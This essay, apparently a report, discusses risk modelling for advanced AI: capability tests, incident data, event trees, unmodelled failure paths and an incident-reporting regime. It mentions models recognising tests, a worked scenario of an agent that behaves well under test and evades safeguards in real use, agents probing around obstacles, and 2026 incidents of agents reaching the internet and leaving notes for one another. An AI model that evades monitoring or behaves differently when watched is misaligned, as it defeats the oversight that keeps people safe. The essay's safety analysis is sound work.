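A capability test can show that a model can do something, but not how likely anyone is to use that ability or how much harm would follow. Workshop participants worried that models reach the top of the scale, recognise that they are being tested, or do well because a developer has optimised for the test. Companies also report results in different formats, which makes them hard to compare. The participants favoured building tests around a particular risk scenario and, as an early step, improving reporting standards.

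The participants said incident data has the familiar problems of selective reporting and missing detail. Even in cybersecurity, databases of known software flaws rarely record AI's contribution. Damage estimates also vary so much between sources that it is hard to check a risk model against past incidents.

The baseline is also disappearing, because once criminals use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe ordinary attacks without it. Murray and colleagues' third step will then depend on increasingly old data. Researchers could still run trials comparing people who attempt a task with and without AI, but a trial can't reproduce the number of criminals or their motives.

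**Expert judgement** is slow, expensive and open to bias, and few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Skilled general forecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions. Language models are cheap substitutes, but using them to estimate the danger of systems like themselves is circular. Experts also need tests or incidents to calibrate their judgement, so relying on them more can't fully make up for poor data.

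The workshop's main remedy was to use several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but show that the same defence would reduce it most, which may be enough to choose a defence. This shared result is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same tests and the same few experts.

Checking the models remains the hardest problem because the disasters they describe have not happened. Analysts can still test individual parts, for example by comparing a trial's results with the corresponding estimate. They can also vary each assumption to see which ones change the answer. The participants thought the models should be updated after a new attack, the arrival of a much stronger AI model or a failed assumption, and not only on a fixed timetable.

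### Can a model include failures nobody has foreseen?

The main objection to all three methods, which Wisakanto and colleagues accept, is that nobody can list the ways an AI system might fail. A reactor has pumps and valves with known functions and failure rates, but an AI model has no comparable parts that engineers can assess one by one. A capable agent may also find a route that its designers never considered. Failing to make a model do something dangerous in tests does not prove that it can't.

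Lessons from other industries apply partly because many of the safeguards around a model are ordinary engineering. An analyst can treat the agent as one unpredictable component and still examine the passwords, network connections and alarm procedures. Before July 2026, probably few analysts would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would leave notes for each other in a shared internal service. They could much more easily have predicted that an agent would get onto the internet, and that scenario would have raised the same questions about isolation and who could stop the test.

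*Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) suggests another way to narrow the problem, which is to define the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate, as developers of self-driving cars do for their cars. Listing every failure of a general-purpose model is hopeless, but it is much more realistic for a coding agent with five tools and access to one company's files. The analysis applies only to that use, and the company has to repeat it when it gives the agent another tool.

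Unlike a burst pipe, an agent that meets an obstacle may keep trying to get around it, which the simple tree doesn't account for. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of getting past every safeguard, and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An analyst therefore needs to know how many attempts an agent can make before somebody stops it. Limiting that number could reduce the risk more than strengthening any single barrier.

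Leaving paths out of the model also makes the estimate of total risk too low. Murray and colleagues set the probability of unmodelled paths to zero for simplicity, although they acknowledge that such paths exist. Suppose modelled paths lead to serious harm in 0.001 of cases and unmodelled ones in another 0.002. A tenfold improvement in containment might appear to remove 90% of the risk, but if it did not affect the unmodelled paths, the true total would fall by only 30%, from 0.003 to 0.0021.

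For this reason, the workshop concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk. This holds only if the estimates for the listed paths are not too high. An incomplete model can still show which of two known safeguards is weaker, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe enough to release. The NRC's risk models missed 30% of the more significant precursors in one decade, even though engineers understood nuclear plants far better than they understand AI systems.

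The possibility that a system behaves differently when tested is harder to answer, because it affects the known branches as well as the missing ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent behaves well in tests and tries to evade its safeguards in real use. If it does, detection fails with a probability of 0.8, and blocking and containment each fail half the time. Otherwise the original figures hold. The overall probability of serious harm is then

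0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.021

or about 21 times the first estimate. Almost all of the risk now comes from one assumption that ordinary tests cannot check.

The calculation shows that further work on the other probabilities would be nearly pointless until someone has better evidence about this one, though it doesn't establish whether 10% is right. That evidence could come from monitoring real use or from tests that are harder for the model to recognise. Writing down the 10% lets a reviewer dispute it, whereas a developer who reports only that a model passed its tests has assumed the probability is zero without saying so.

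Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are difficult for AI because developers can't fully explain a model's decisions. A limit outside the model can be more dependable. For example, an agent with no connection to a payment system cannot move money through it, whatever it decides. Someone still has to check that the connection is absent, because such assumptions can be wrong. Anthropic found that test machines it believed were offline had internet access.

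### Turning safety claims into reportable events

A risk model improves only if its owner learns when an assumption fails. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a rule for reporting such failures. Before releasing one of the most capable AI systems, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack. A reportable incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument.

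For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. If the developer later finds someone using the model to plan such an interception at an electricity substation, it would have to report the event within 24 hours of the discovery, even if the attack has done no damage. A government agency could then investigate and require changes, including to the safety case.

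Ortega's rule resembles nuclear reporting. Ortega describes a US plant that notified the NRC in 2024 because its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The event was reportable because a safeguard had failed, whether or not it was needed that day. By contrast, under the OECD's definition, an event is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. An engineer dealing with an emergency may not know whether it could, and Ortega's rule would make the company work out much of this in advance.

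The rule would work especially well with an event tree, because each branch can be stated as a claim. For example, a developer could claim that when blocking fails, containment fails no more than 5% of the time. One containment failure in 20 such cases would be consistent with that claim. Four or more would have less than a 2% chance if the claim were true, so they should trigger a full report. A regulator would also need to know how many times containment held, which would supply some of the exposure data that AI records usually lack.

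Ortega doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and acknowledges a worse problem, that developers could reduce the number of reportable events by making as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each safety case and insist on broad claims, such as one that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would catch more events, but people could keep arguing about what counts as unacceptable. Requiring a numerical claim for each major safeguard would be harder to evade, although a developer could still choose a number so lenient that few events would contradict it.

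The proposal also covers only systems released to the public, so it would have missed the main agent incidents of 2026, which began in tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. For a test like OpenAI's, the claims might be that agents cannot reach the internet and that staff will stop the test if they do. The events of May 2026 would then have counted as incidents, as they could under the federal guidance.
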